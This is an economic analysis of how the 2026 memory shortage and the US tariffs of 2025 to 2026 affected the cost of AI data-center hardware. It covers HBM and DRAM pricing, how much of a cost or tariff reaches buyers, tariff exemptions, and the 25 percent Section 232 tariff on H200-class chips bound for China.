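TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that HBM will take 22 percent of the three companies' DRAM wafers in 2026 but provide only 9 percent of the bits. By that estimate, a bit of HBM needs nearly three times as much wafer as a bit of ordinary memory, so each production line that switches to HBM removes far more ordinary memory from the market than it adds in HBM.

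Then demand for ordinary memory grew as well. TrendForce reports that cloud companies were shifting from training models to running them for customers, and were buying more general-purpose servers, which use standard memory modules, to do so. New factory space takes years to build, so suppliers could add output in 2026 mainly by improving their manufacturing processes.

Higher prices accounted for nearly all of the growth in DRAM revenue. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4 percent. The average price was therefore about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier. Gartner (2026), another research firm, expected revenue from all types of memory to rise from $220 billion in 2025 to $837 billion in 2026.

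### HBM prices lagged behind

Buyers and sellers of HBM usually settle prices once a year, and they began negotiating 2026 prices early. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that Nvidia opened talks in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power, and that the first prices agreed for 2026 were well below those of 2025. As the shortage spread, suppliers reopened some of those contracts.

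Accounts of HBM prices in 2026 differ. TrendForce expected a slight increase for HBM3E, the main type that year. TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Plan ~20% HBM3E Price Hike for 2026* (2025) cites a Korean press report that the two companies had raised prices by nearly 20 percent, though that increase may have applied only to additional orders. But in June 2026 TrendForce wrote that falling HBM contract prices were holding back SK hynix's average selling price. The June account deserves the most weight because it describes a quarter that had already ended. On any of these accounts, HBM was spared most of the price surge.

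Annual contracts covered the memory inside Nvidia's accelerators, while ordinary memory, much of which goes elsewhere in the server, nearly quadrupled in price. This difference explains much about Nvidia's margin.

The gap could not last, because memory makers can choose what to produce. HBM3E had once cost four or five times as much as ordinary server memory, but by the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, a wafer of ordinary server memory brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. Suppliers would therefore keep making HBM only if customers paid more for it, and that was the background to the negotiations for 2027.

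TrendForce estimated in August that HBM contract prices could rise by 70 to 140 percent in 2027. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's price range for HBM4, the next generation, as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Epoch AI's estimate for HBM3E is about $15 per gigabyte. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports a higher figure of $53 per gigabyte from the investment bank Bernstein.

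TrendForce forecasts that ordinary memory prices will rise much more slowly in 2027, by 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two quarters. Because prices climbed throughout 2026, this forecast still implies an average price in 2027 about 45 percent above the 2026 average.

### The won

Exchange rates cannot explain any of these price increases. The won fell from roughly 1,440 per dollar at the end of 2025 to 1,523.5 on March 31, 2026, which lowered Korean wages and other local costs in dollars during the quarter when the price of ordinary DRAM almost doubled. To cause such an increase, the won would have had to nearly double in value, even if every cost were in won and buyers paid the full increase.

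The weak won added to the Korean companies' profits, since each dollar of sales brought in about 6 percent more won than it had three months earlier, but the effect was small compared with that of a 95 percent price increase.

### Why a small cost increase may never reach the buyer

In a market with spare capacity, a higher cost makes a company's last few sales unprofitable, so it sells a little less at a slightly higher price. In the textbook case of a monopolist whose sales fall steadily as its price rises, the buyer pays half of the cost increase.

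A shortage removes that mechanism. Suppose Nvidia can get enough memory for 1,000 accelerators, and customers would buy 1,500 at $35,000 each. If wafers become 10 percent more expensive, each accelerator costs $115 more to make, but Nvidia can still sell all 1,000. Its best price is still the most that the thousandth-keenest buyer will pay, which doesn't depend on the cost of wafers, so the $115 comes out of Nvidia's profit. If the Taiwan dollar fell, Nvidia or TSMC would similarly keep the savings.

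Memory prices seem to have followed what buyers could afford. TrendForce attributed slower increases in late 2026 partly to PC and smartphone makers being close to the highest prices they could absorb. Cloud companies had been more willing to accept higher prices, and other customers had to match those prices to get any supply.

TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) describes multiyear contracts that cap the prices suppliers can charge several US cloud companies. By December, such caps covered nearly half of the volume purchased. A supplier whose price has reached the cap must absorb any further increase in its costs.

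A supplier that has held its price down to keep customers loyal can more easily defend an increase when it follows a large rise in costs that they all know about. Customers would not accept a 1 percent move in the Taiwan dollar as a reason. Nvidia seems to have been charging less than it could, since its customers were waiting in line. TrendForce argues that expensive memory gives Nvidia "greater justification" for raising prices, and Bernstein expects it to pass the cost of HBM4 on to customers, though neither is a statement from Nvidia.

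### How the shortage reached buyers

The clearest effect is on the price of complete systems. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs will cost a large cloud company about $7.8 million, up from about $4 million for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory makes up about a quarter of the new price, or $2 million. Tom's Hardware puts the increase in memory cost at 485 percent and Zafar at 435 percent. Either way, memory added about $1.6 million per rack, a little over two-fifths of the total increase. Some of that $1.6 million pays for additional memory. The rest of the total increase pays for faster chips, better networking and cooling. Bernstein estimates that the whole rack will cost $9.1 million.

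Over five years of continuous use, the older rack costs about $1.27 per GPU-hour and the new one about $2.47, excluding electricity, the building and the owner's profit. A cloud company has to recover at least that much on average from its customers. A Rubin GPU does far more work in an hour, so the cost of a given computation need not double and could fall.

Cloud companies began to mention component prices in their spending plans. Somala notes that Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its capital expenditure to higher component prices, and also points to Meta, which raised its planned spending range by $10 billion. Paying higher prices adds no computing capacity, so with a fixed budget Microsoft would have had to order about $25 billion less equipment.

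TrendForce's estimate is far higher, with memory taking 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. These shares are hard to reconcile with its forecast that total spending will grow by 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027. For every $100 of total spending in 2025, the companies would spend $105 on everything except memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027. Spending on processors, buildings and power would have to fall by almost a tenth in a year when TrendForce also expects AI chip shipments to grow. Either the memory shares are too high or the spending forecast is too low. Morgan Stanley's estimate that memory makes up a quarter of the price of a rack fits the rest of the evidence better, though it leaves out the cloud companies' ordinary servers, which contain a lot of memory and no expensive GPUs.

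TrendForce also expects buyers to economize, perhaps by ordering systems with less memory. A company that does this can meet its target number of accelerators and still get less useful compute, because a model that doesn't fit in one chip's memory has to run across several.

A shortage raises costs soonest for AI developers that rent computing on short contracts, because they pay the current market price, while a five-year lease fixes the price in advance. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter after a profit in the second, and that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. The loss was about 3 percent of its $17 billion in revenue. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on convertible notes.) Anthropic's explanation doesn't separate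 the memory shortage from the wider competition for computing capacity, to which its own rapid growth contributed.

### Compared with the currency shock of 2025

We can use the B200 estimate to compare the effects of a stronger Taiwan dollar and higher HBM prices. If the Taiwan dollar rises by 10 percent and TSMC charges 7.5 percent more to protect its margin, the increase applies to the wafers and, assuming similar costs, to the packaging. The HBM price increases are TrendForce's range for 2027.

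| Shock | Added cost per B200 | Price rise if Nvidia passes on only the added cost | Price rise if Nvidia keeps its margin percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan dollar up 10% | $170 | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| HBM up 70% | $2,560 | 7% | 40% |
| HBM up 140% | $5,130 | 15% | 80% |

The memory increase would be 15 to 30 times as large as the currency increase. The price increases in the last column are probably unrealistic for the HBM rows, since few buyers would accept an 80 percent increase on a chip when Nvidia's cost of making it had risen by 15 percent of the chip's price.

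Ordinary memory had already raised costs by more than that by late 2026. Morgan Stanley's figure of an extra $1.6 million per rack comes to about $22,000 per GPU, some of it for additional memory, compared with the $170 that TSMC might have charged.

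## The tariffs of 2025 and 2026 and the exemption for computers

A US tariff applies to a server's whole value, so a 10 percent duty on a $4 million rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs comes to $400,000, or about $5,600 per GPU. That is more than 30 times the $170 per GPU that a 10 percent rise in the Taiwan dollar might add. In April 2025 the United States began charging tariffs of at least 10 percent on goods from most countries, but it exempted computers and chips within days.

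The legal basis for the country-wide tariffs has changed twice since then, and each new tariff needed its own list of exempt goods.

| Start | Legal basis | General rate | Servers and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 5, 2025 | Emergency powers | 10%, later higher for many countries | Exempt, though Chinese goods still owed other duties |
| February 2026 | Section 122 | 15% for most countries, for up to 150 days | Still mostly exempt |
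| July 24, 2026 | Section 301 | 10% on some Taiwanese goods | Unclear |
| Proposed November 25, 2026 | Section 301 | Capped at 15% for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the EU | Reportedly left out |

### The exemption of April 2025

President Trump announced the first of these tariffs on April 2, 2025, under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. On April 11 he signed a memorandum, the White House's *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257* (2025), specifying which goods counted as exempt "semiconductors". The law firm Thompson Hine noted in *White House Releases List of Products Not Subject to Reciprocal Tariffs* (2025) that the definition was broad.

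Another law firm, Thompson Coburn (2025), listed the exempt tariff codes, which include 8471 for computers (including servers), 8473.30 for computer parts such as GPU boards, and 8542 for chips. The list also covers network switches, solid-state drives, smartphones and chipmaking machines. The exemption applied to imports from every country and was retroactive to April 5, so importers who had already paid could correct their customs entries.

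The exemption covered only the new country-wide tariffs. Chinese goods were still subject to a separate 20 percent duty that the administration had tied to fentanyl, and many were also subject to older Section 301 duties. Gopinath and Neiman (2025) found in *The Incidence of Tariffs* that US demand shifted toward laptops from Vietnam and Taiwan, which faced no new tariff, and away from laptops that did.

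*The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, published in the economics newsletter Apricitas in the second half of 2025, put exempt imports of computers and parts at $34 billion a month. Imports of the large computers common in data centers were running at $235 billion a year, more than three times their level before ChatGPT. Apricitas estimated that without the exemption importers would have paid an extra $8.9 billion so far that year at the 10 percent baseline rate, or $19.2 billion at the country rates then in force. The second figure implies an average rate of about 22 percent. At that rate, the tariff on the $4 million rack would be roughly $12,000 per GPU. Both of the newsletter's estimates assume that importers would have bought the same amount of equipment if they had to pay the tariffs.

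Statutory rates are therefore a poor guide to what importers paid. Gopinath and Neiman compared the two for September 2025. Taiwanese goods faced a statutory rate of 28 percent, but importers paid an average of 8 percent. The figures for semiconductors were 24 and 9 percent. They inferred the statutory rates from customs data by taking the highest rate anyone paid that month on each product from each country.

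Even 9 percent looks too high for data-center chips. American Action Forum's *A Semi Semiconductor Tariff* gives an average tariff of only 0.7 percent on just over $200 billion of semiconductors and related components imported from January to October 2025. The two averages probably cover different products, and Gopinath and Neiman weight theirs by 2024 trade, when China supplied a larger share. The evidence is clearer for servers. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) report in *Tariffs in 2025* that computers and telecommunications equipment entered duty-free in December 2025. The average tariff on all US imports that month was 9.6 percent.

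### After the Supreme Court ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the emergency-powers tariffs. The administration soon replaced them under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary tariffs to deal with a balance-of-payments deficit. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal describe the replacement as a uniform 15 percent tariff on most trading partners. The exemption for servers had applied to the old tariffs, so the new one could have covered servers. But *Much more than microchips* (Horwich 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reported in May that exemptions still covered about as much AI equipment as before.

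The government also began to refund the tariffs that the court had struck down. Buyers of servers have little to gain, since the tariffs applied to so little of their equipment. They may have paid more for transformers or cooling units, but the refund goes to the importer, so a data center developer that bought a unit from a US distributor has no automatic claim to the money.

Section 122 tariffs expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the administration needed longer-lasting tariffs. Section 301 tariffs require an investigation first but can last for years, as those on Chinese goods have since 2018. In March 2026 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) announced in its *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations* (2026) that it would examine excess manufacturing capacity abroad. Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026) lists 16 economies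 under investigation and traces the decision to the Supreme Court ruling. USTR also investigated 60 economies, including Taiwan, over their failure to keep out goods made with forced labor.

New Section 301 duties took effect on July 24, 2026, at 10 percent on some Taiwanese goods. They appear to be the forced-labor duties that International Trade Insights' *Section 301 tariffs* describes. How much AI hardware they cover is unclear.

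### The proposals of November 2026

On November 25, 2026, USTR (2026) concluded that 14 of the 16 economies had policies on manufacturing capacity that unreasonably burdened US commerce, and proposed tariffs on all 14. Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reported headline rates of 20 to 40 percent, with lower caps for economies that have trade deals with Washington or are negotiating them. The cap would be 15 percent for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the European Union and Switzerland, in line with terms they had already negotiated, and 18 percent for Malaysia and Thailand. Vietnam's rate would be 20 percent with a trade agreement and 35 percent without one. China's would be 20 percent on top of earlier duties of about 25 percent. It would rise to 40 percent if China's trade truce with the United States, due to expire on January 10, 2027, collapsed.

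None of this is in force. USTR plans a public hearing on January 25, 2027. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that the agency has given no date for a final decision. USTR took existing Section 301 duties into account when it set the rates, so Taiwan's 15 percent would not simply be added to the 10 percent from July.

The proposals reportedly leave out semiconductors, computers and servers. The 15 percent cap includes ordinary customs duties, which are zero for computers and chips, so the tariff on a server without an exemption could be the full 15 percent. Taiwan and Mexico were the two main sources of servers in 2025, and Taiwan supplied slightly more than half of their combined total. If only Taiwanese servers were tariffed at 15 percent, and buyers bore the whole cost, an average data center would cost 4 to 5 percent more.

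Mexico is one of the two economies for which USTR has not yet reached a finding. Its servers currently have a second protection from tariffs, because goods that meet the rules of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) can largely avoid them. Gopinath and Neiman found that, as tariffs rose, the compliant share of imports from Mexico and Canada went from below 50 percent in 2024 to nearly 90 percent by September 2025.

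### Waugh's study of AI-related imports

The most detailed study of AI-related imports began as an attempt to explain why trade with Mexico had held up despite the tariffs. Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026) reports that Neel Kashkari, the president of the Minneapolis Fed, kept asking why, and the economist Michael Waugh set out to find the answer.

Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a large language model to sort all 18,364 product codes in the US import data by their relevance to building and running AI infrastructure. The model compared each code with information about the industries that make and use such goods, then rated its relevance as high, medium or low and explained the rating. It rated 645 codes as high. Computer hardware accounts for about half the value of trade in these products. The rest is electrical, networking and cooling equipment and specialty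 materials (Conversable Economist, *How AI boosts international trade*, 2026).

Imports of AI-related products were 73 percent higher in 2025 than in 2023, while other imports grew by only 3 percent. The two had followed nearly identical trends until early 2024. Horwich reports that the average tariff in 2025 was 4.5 percent on AI-related goods and 12.1 percent on other goods, and that exemptions covered about 69 percent of AI-related imports. If the exempt goods were tariff-free, the average rate on the other 31 percent must have been about 14.5 percent. Data center builders therefore got no special treatment on equipment outside the exemption, and may have paid a slightly higher rate than importers of other goods.

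The results depend on how well the model sorted the codes. Waugh tried different prompts and a simpler method without a language model, and got similar results. But a customs code doesn't show who will use the product. One of the 645 codes is for refined copper cathodes, whose import value rose 150 percent after 2023. Data centers use a lot of copper, but so do many other buyers, and traders had a reason to import it early because the government was considering a copper tariff. The growth figures are also in current dollars, so they include price increases. This matters most for early 2026, when memory prices were rising sharply. Imports of AI-related goods in January 2026 were 111 percent above their 2023 monthly average.

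The total is also uncertain. Horwich puts it at $379 billion for 2025, about 12 percent of a year's US goods imports, while Waugh's own figure of 23 percent implies more than $700 billion. The smaller number may count only the computer hardware.

AI-related imports began growing faster than other imports more than a year before the tariffs, so the exemption did not start the boom, but it kept the tariffs from making the boom more expensive. A later paper by Waugh and three other economists, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *More evidence on the effects of recent tariffs* (2026), estimates the tariffs' wider effect. In their model, tariffs on capital goods such as servers reduce demand in the economy, while tariffs on consumer goods and materials affect supply. The 2025 tariffs fell mainly on consumer goods, which limited the damage to output but added to inflation. Without the investment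 boom, imports in the model fall by 10 percent and economic activity by 0.7 percent.

### Who pays a tariff

Economists measure pass-through by comparing products whose tariffs rose by different amounts. They usually calculate an average price for each product from each country by dividing the value of imports by the quantity. If this price, which excludes the duty, stays the same when the tariff rises, the importer bears the whole tariff.

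Gopinath and Neiman compared September 2025 with September 2024 and found pass-through of 94 percent, which they revised to 92 percent in the published version of their article. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal used quarterly changes and estimated 90 percent, with results between 80 and 100 percent depending on the time span and controls. ITIF's *Through November 2025, US Consumers, Businesses Bore 86 Percent Economic Burden Tariffs* (2026) cites work by Mary Amiti and colleagues, who found that importers' share of the tariff burden was 94 percent over the first eight months of 2025 and had fallen to 86 percent by November.

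Two studies found much lower pass-through. Durante and York, in *Exporters Bore Higher Share of the 2025 Tariffs than Previously Estimated*, cite the trade economist Caroline Freund's conclusion that importers bore 53 percent of the 2025 tariffs. They also cite Ganapati and Hottman's estimate of 60 percent for the 2018–19 round.

| Study | Tariffs studied | Share borne by US importers |
|---|---|---|
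| Gopinath and Neiman | 2018–19 | 80% |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 2018–19 | 87% |
| Ganapati and Hottman | 2018–19 | 60% |
| Gopinath and Neiman | 2025 | 94% (92% as published) |
| Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal | 2025 | 90% |
| Amiti and colleagues | 2025 | 94%, later 86% |
| Freund | 2025 | 53% |

Freund weights each product by how much of it the United States imported before the tariffs, so a product with $100 billion of imports counts far more than one with $100. Durante and York consider this weighting the key to the low result, but it can't be the whole explanation. Gopinath and Neiman also tried weighting by trade and still got 88 percent, although with a standard error of 13 points. Freund's method may also count some switches to cheaper, lower-quality goods as price cuts, even though an importer who switches is still worse off.

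Ganapati and Hottman argue that when a tariff reduces an exporter's sales, each unit may cost more to make because the exporter loses economies of scale. An exporter that then holds its price steady accepts a lower profit, even though no price cut appears in the trade data. This matters for judging who lost from the tariff, but it doesn't change what the buyer pays.

Most of the evidence puts the importer's share at 80 percent or more in the first year, but Freund's estimate is a good reason not to treat that as settled.

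### Would buyers of AI servers pay?

These studies contain almost no direct evidence about AI servers, because importers mostly paid no tariff on them. Gopinath and Neiman do report pass-through of 134 percent for semiconductors and electronic components. But in their sector figures, they attribute any price increase above the earlier trend to the tariff, and there were other reasons for chip prices to rise in 2025.

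Their theory is more useful here:

**pass-through = 1 ÷ (1 + markup sensitivity + cost sensitivity)**

Markup sensitivity is high if a seller would cut its profit margin to avoid losing customers to rivals. Cost sensitivity is high if each unit becomes much cheaper to make when the seller makes fewer. If both are zero, the buyer pays the whole tariff. The formula for exchange rates has one more factor, the share of the seller's costs that are in its own currency. This makes exchange-rate pass-through lower than tariff pass-through. Gopinath and Neiman measured it at about 7 percent in 2018–19 and 8 percent in 2025.

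A high profit margin does not by itself make a seller absorb a tariff. If a 1 percent price increase always reduces a seller's sales by the same percentage, its most profitable markup stays the same, and it passes on the whole tariff whether its margin is 10 percent or 80 percent. Nvidia's margin shows how much of a tariff it could absorb, but it would need a reason to do so.

Competition normally gives a seller a reason to absorb part of a tariff, since it risks losing business to rivals that don't face one. But Nvidia's main rivals also rely on chips made in Taiwan. A tariff that covered all of them would give none of them an advantage, which suggests high pass-through. Gopinath and Neiman also checked whether pass-through was lower for goods that came from only a few countries, and found no clear relationship. For example, nearly 80 percent of imported toys and games came from China, and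 importers still paid essentially the whole tariff. But thousands of companies can make toys within one country, so the result is weak evidence about a market with only a few companies.

The shortage works in the other direction, shifting the tariff onto Nvidia. With supply fixed, Nvidia would absorb a tariff that every buyer owed, just as it would absorb a higher wafer cost. But buyers outside the United States don't owe the tariff, so American buyers would have to bear part of it to outbid them. If all buyers cut their orders by the same percentage when the price rises, the share of a small tariff that US buyers bear equals the share of demand outside the United States. If the US accounts for three-quarters of demand, a 10 percent tariff raises American buyers' costs by about 2.5 percent and lowers the price Nvidia receives by about 7.5 percent. Export controls that keep Nvidia from selling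 to China reduce foreign competition for the chips, so they would push even more of the tariff onto Nvidia.

That calculation fails if Nvidia charges less than it could, as the line of waiting customers suggests. Nvidia could then keep its price the same, let customers pay the tariff and still sell everything it makes. Pass-through could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter of the tariff to all of it, depending on how Nvidia sets its prices. CCIA's assumption of nearly 100 percent is a reasonable worst case for buyers, but the research on ordinary imports does not confirm it.

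Durante and York point out that trade statistics record the country a product comes from, not who owns the company that sells it. If Nvidia cut its price to a Taiwanese server maker, the server would arrive with a lower declared value, and an economist might conclude that a foreign exporter had absorbed the tariff, even though much of the lost profit would belong to Nvidia, a California company.

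### Metals, power and cooling

The pass-through research applies much better to the equipment that was not exempt, because importers paid tariffs on it and many companies sell it. Gopinath and Neiman found that the tariff on electrical equipment and components rose by 18.5 percentage points in the year to September 2025, and they saw no sign that foreign sellers absorbed the increase. For communications equipment, which faced a smaller increase, pass-through was only 44 percent.

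Steel, aluminum and copper have their own tariffs under Section 232, which the Supreme Court ruling did not affect. The first Trump administration imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum in 2018. In 2025 the second Trump administration raised the aluminum tariff to 25 percent, then doubled both to 50 percent, and added a 50 percent tariff on copper on August 1. Refined copper is exempt until a review in January 2027. CSIS estimates that the United States imports about 26 percent of the steel it uses and half of its aluminum. US producers can charge more when imports become more expensive, so a builder that buys American steel doesn't necessarily avoid the cost.

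The tariffs also apply to finished products made with these metals, but only if the government lists the product's tariff code. The list leaves out GPU boards, server racks, network equipment, large diesel generators, backup power systems and switchgear. About 64 percent of a data center's capital cost is hardware that the metal tariffs don't cover.

The position of cooling equipment is less clear. CSIS says cooling systems are not on the list, but it also names cooling units as one of the main items exposed, possibly because some of their parts, such as compressors and coils, are covered even if the complete system is not. Imports make up 30 to 60 percent of the content of a cooling system made in the United States.

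By a rough calculation, the tariff adds less than 2 cents to each dollar spent on a data center. In McKinsey's breakdown, electrical, cooling and other facility equipment accounts for 12 cents of that dollar. Suppose that 4 of those cents go to cooling, that 60 percent of the cooling equipment's content is imported and that all of the imported content is taxed at 50 percent. The tariff then adds 1.2 cents. If structural steel accounts for another cent, the tariff on it adds at most half a cent.

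CSIS warns that tariffs on parts could, in the worst case, add hundreds of billions of dollars to a US buildout that it estimates at $2.7 trillion. Even $200 billion would be more than 7 percent of the total. For the metal tariffs alone to add that much, the full 50 percent rate would have to apply to goods worth about 15 percent of all data center spending. That seems unlikely, given how many products CSIS lists as exempt.

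The country-wide tariffs probably cost somewhat more while they were at their 2025 level. If all 12 cents of facility equipment had been imported and subject to the extra 18.5 percent, the tariffs would have added 2.2 cents per dollar. The true figure was lower because some of the equipment is made in the United States and some comes from Mexico duty-free. By comparison, a 15 percent tariff on every imported server would add 8 to 9 cents if buyers bore all of it.

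## The 25 percent US tariff on advanced chips

The United States has had a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips since January 15, 2026, but US data centers have paid almost nothing under it. President Trump imposed it in Proclamation 11002, a Section 232 order he signed on January 14. It covers two chip models, neither of them the newest, mainly when they pass through the United States on their way to China.

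The Commerce Department began investigating chip imports in April 2025 and sent Trump its report that December. The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main findings. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of the chips it needs. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded that this dependence threatened national security and recommended acting in two phases. The first consists of trade negotiations and the narrow 25 percent tariff. The second would be a broader tariff at a "significant" rate, with reductions for companies that invest in US chip production. Only the first tariff is in force, and Trump would have to issue another proclamation to impose the second.

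### Which products owe the tariff

The tariff applies to a product that falls under one of three tariff codes, contains a chip within certain performance limits and is not for an exempt use. The codes are 8471.50 and 8471.80, for processing units and other computer units, and 8473.30, for computer parts. The code for loose chips is not on the list, so the tariff applies only to boards and machines. The importer of a server that contains a covered chip pays 25 percent of the whole server's value.

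The performance limits use two measures. One is memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between a chip and its memory each second. The other comes from US export controls:

**total processing performance = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second × bit length**

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip companies count each step as two operations, so the formula doubles the number of steps. Nvidia's rating for the H200, 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, already includes this doubling, so the chip's total processing performance is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

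The tariff covers chips that score between 14,000 and 17,500 and have a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, as well as chips that score between 20,800 and 21,100 and have a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. The figures in this table are based on Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Within the limits? |
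|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits seem designed to cover the H200 and the MI325X, the two chips that the White House named in its fact sheet, according to Supply Chain Dive. The tariff does not cover the H100, because its memory is slower, or the B200, because it is too powerful. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which made up most of what the company sold in 2026. Most accelerators that US data centers were buying would therefore have avoided the tariff even without an exemption for data centers.

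### The exempt uses

Seven uses are exempt:

- US data centers
- repairs and replacements in the United States
- US research and development
- US startups
- consumer electronics outside data centers
- civil industrial uses outside data centers
- the US public sector

Lutnick can add others that he considers good for the US technology supply chain.

The data-center exemption covers only facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI training, inference (running trained models), simulation or synthetic data. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, a 100-megawatt facility would cost about $4.4 billion. The owner of a smaller one would have to claim a different exemption, perhaps as a startup, which the annex defines by a securities-law category for companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. A large company that wants a modest cluster of H200s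 for everyday business may not qualify for any of the seven exemptions.

The word "new" also causes difficulty, because a company that replaces old servers in an existing data center may add no load. It could try the exemption for replacements instead. The law firm White & Case's alert *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) notes that the government did not specify what proof an importer needs. Other use-based exemptions require records of where the goods went.

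Products subject to the 25 percent tariff are exempt from the Section 232 tariffs on metals. Trump also exempted them from most of the emergency-powers tariffs, but that exemption stopped mattering a month later, when the Supreme Court struck those tariffs down.

### A tariff on sales to China

The tariff resulted from a change in export policy. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan. He wanted the United States to receive 25 percent of the sales.

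In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider license applications for these chips case by case. An applicant has to show that the United States has enough of the product, that making it for China won't take foundry capacity away from US customers, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips. That last condition brings them under the tariff:

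1. TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan and packages it with memory.
2. Nvidia sends the finished H200 to the United States for testing.
3. The importer pays 25 percent of the declared value when the chip enters. The chip has no exempt use, because its buyer is in China.
4. After the test, Nvidia ships the chip to China and gets none of the duty back.

Under ordinary customs rules, an importer that re-exports unused goods can reclaim 99 percent of the duty, a refund known as drawback. The proclamation rules out drawback, since otherwise the government would have kept almost none of the duty on re-exported chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the administration collects the money as an import tariff.

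The tariff takes a large part of Nvidia's profit, but the sale is still worthwhile. Suppose Nvidia sells $100 worth of H200s, declares that value at the border and earns its usual gross margin of 75 percent before the tariff. The chips cost $25 to make and the duty is another $25, so gross profit falls from $75 to $50.

Nvidia (2026) reported in its filing for the quarter that ended on July 26 that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to its customers. This is rare direct evidence of who pays a tariff on AI accelerators, and it is the opposite of CCIA's assumption that US buyers would bear nearly all of a wider tariff. But the result may not apply to US customers, who were waiting in line for Nvidia's chips, while the Chinese government was discouraging the purchases subject to this tariff.

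### What Nvidia sold to China

China's own restrictions limited sales more than the tariff did. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. It then shipped a fraction of what its licenses allowed. In the quarter to July 26 those shipments brought in less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion in data center revenue.

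Sales picked up in the next quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the three months to October 25. That was about 2.2 percent of its reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion.

The recovery was brief. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that the United States had issued new export rules the day before. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales as chief executive, had resigned the previous week. NPR reported that Nvidia reinstated him on November 23, but it is unclear whether his return will restart the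 shipments.

Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is much stronger evidence that sales are over than the forecast, which would be weak evidence on its own. In August Nvidia had also assumed no revenue from data center computing products in China, and it then sold $2.4 billion of them there.

The duty on the $2.4 billion would be $600 million if all the chips were H200s and Nvidia declared their full sale price at the border. The previous quarter's shipments would add at most about $220 million, so total duty for the two quarters was probably no more than about $820 million. It could be much lower, because a company that imports goods before selling them on can lawfully declare less than the final price, and because some of the Hopper chips may have been H20s, which are too weak for the tariff to cover.

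Chinese companies also buy Nvidia products without going through this process. Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 26, about nine times the maximum possible value of the licensed shipments. That total includes products other than accelerators. Nvidia also classifies these sales by the customer's headquarters, not the product's destination, and some were probably for data centers outside China. The US tariff doesn't apply to an accelerator shipped from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia, because it never enters the United States.

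The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026) reported in August that China had drafted a $295 billion data center plan designed to exclude Nvidia.

### How little US data centers have paid

Hsiao (2026) reported in the DigiTimes article *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with little or no tariff paid. A 25 percent duty on all of these imports would have raised $35.8 billion, more than 40 times the most that Nvidia's sales to China are likely to have raised over two quarters.

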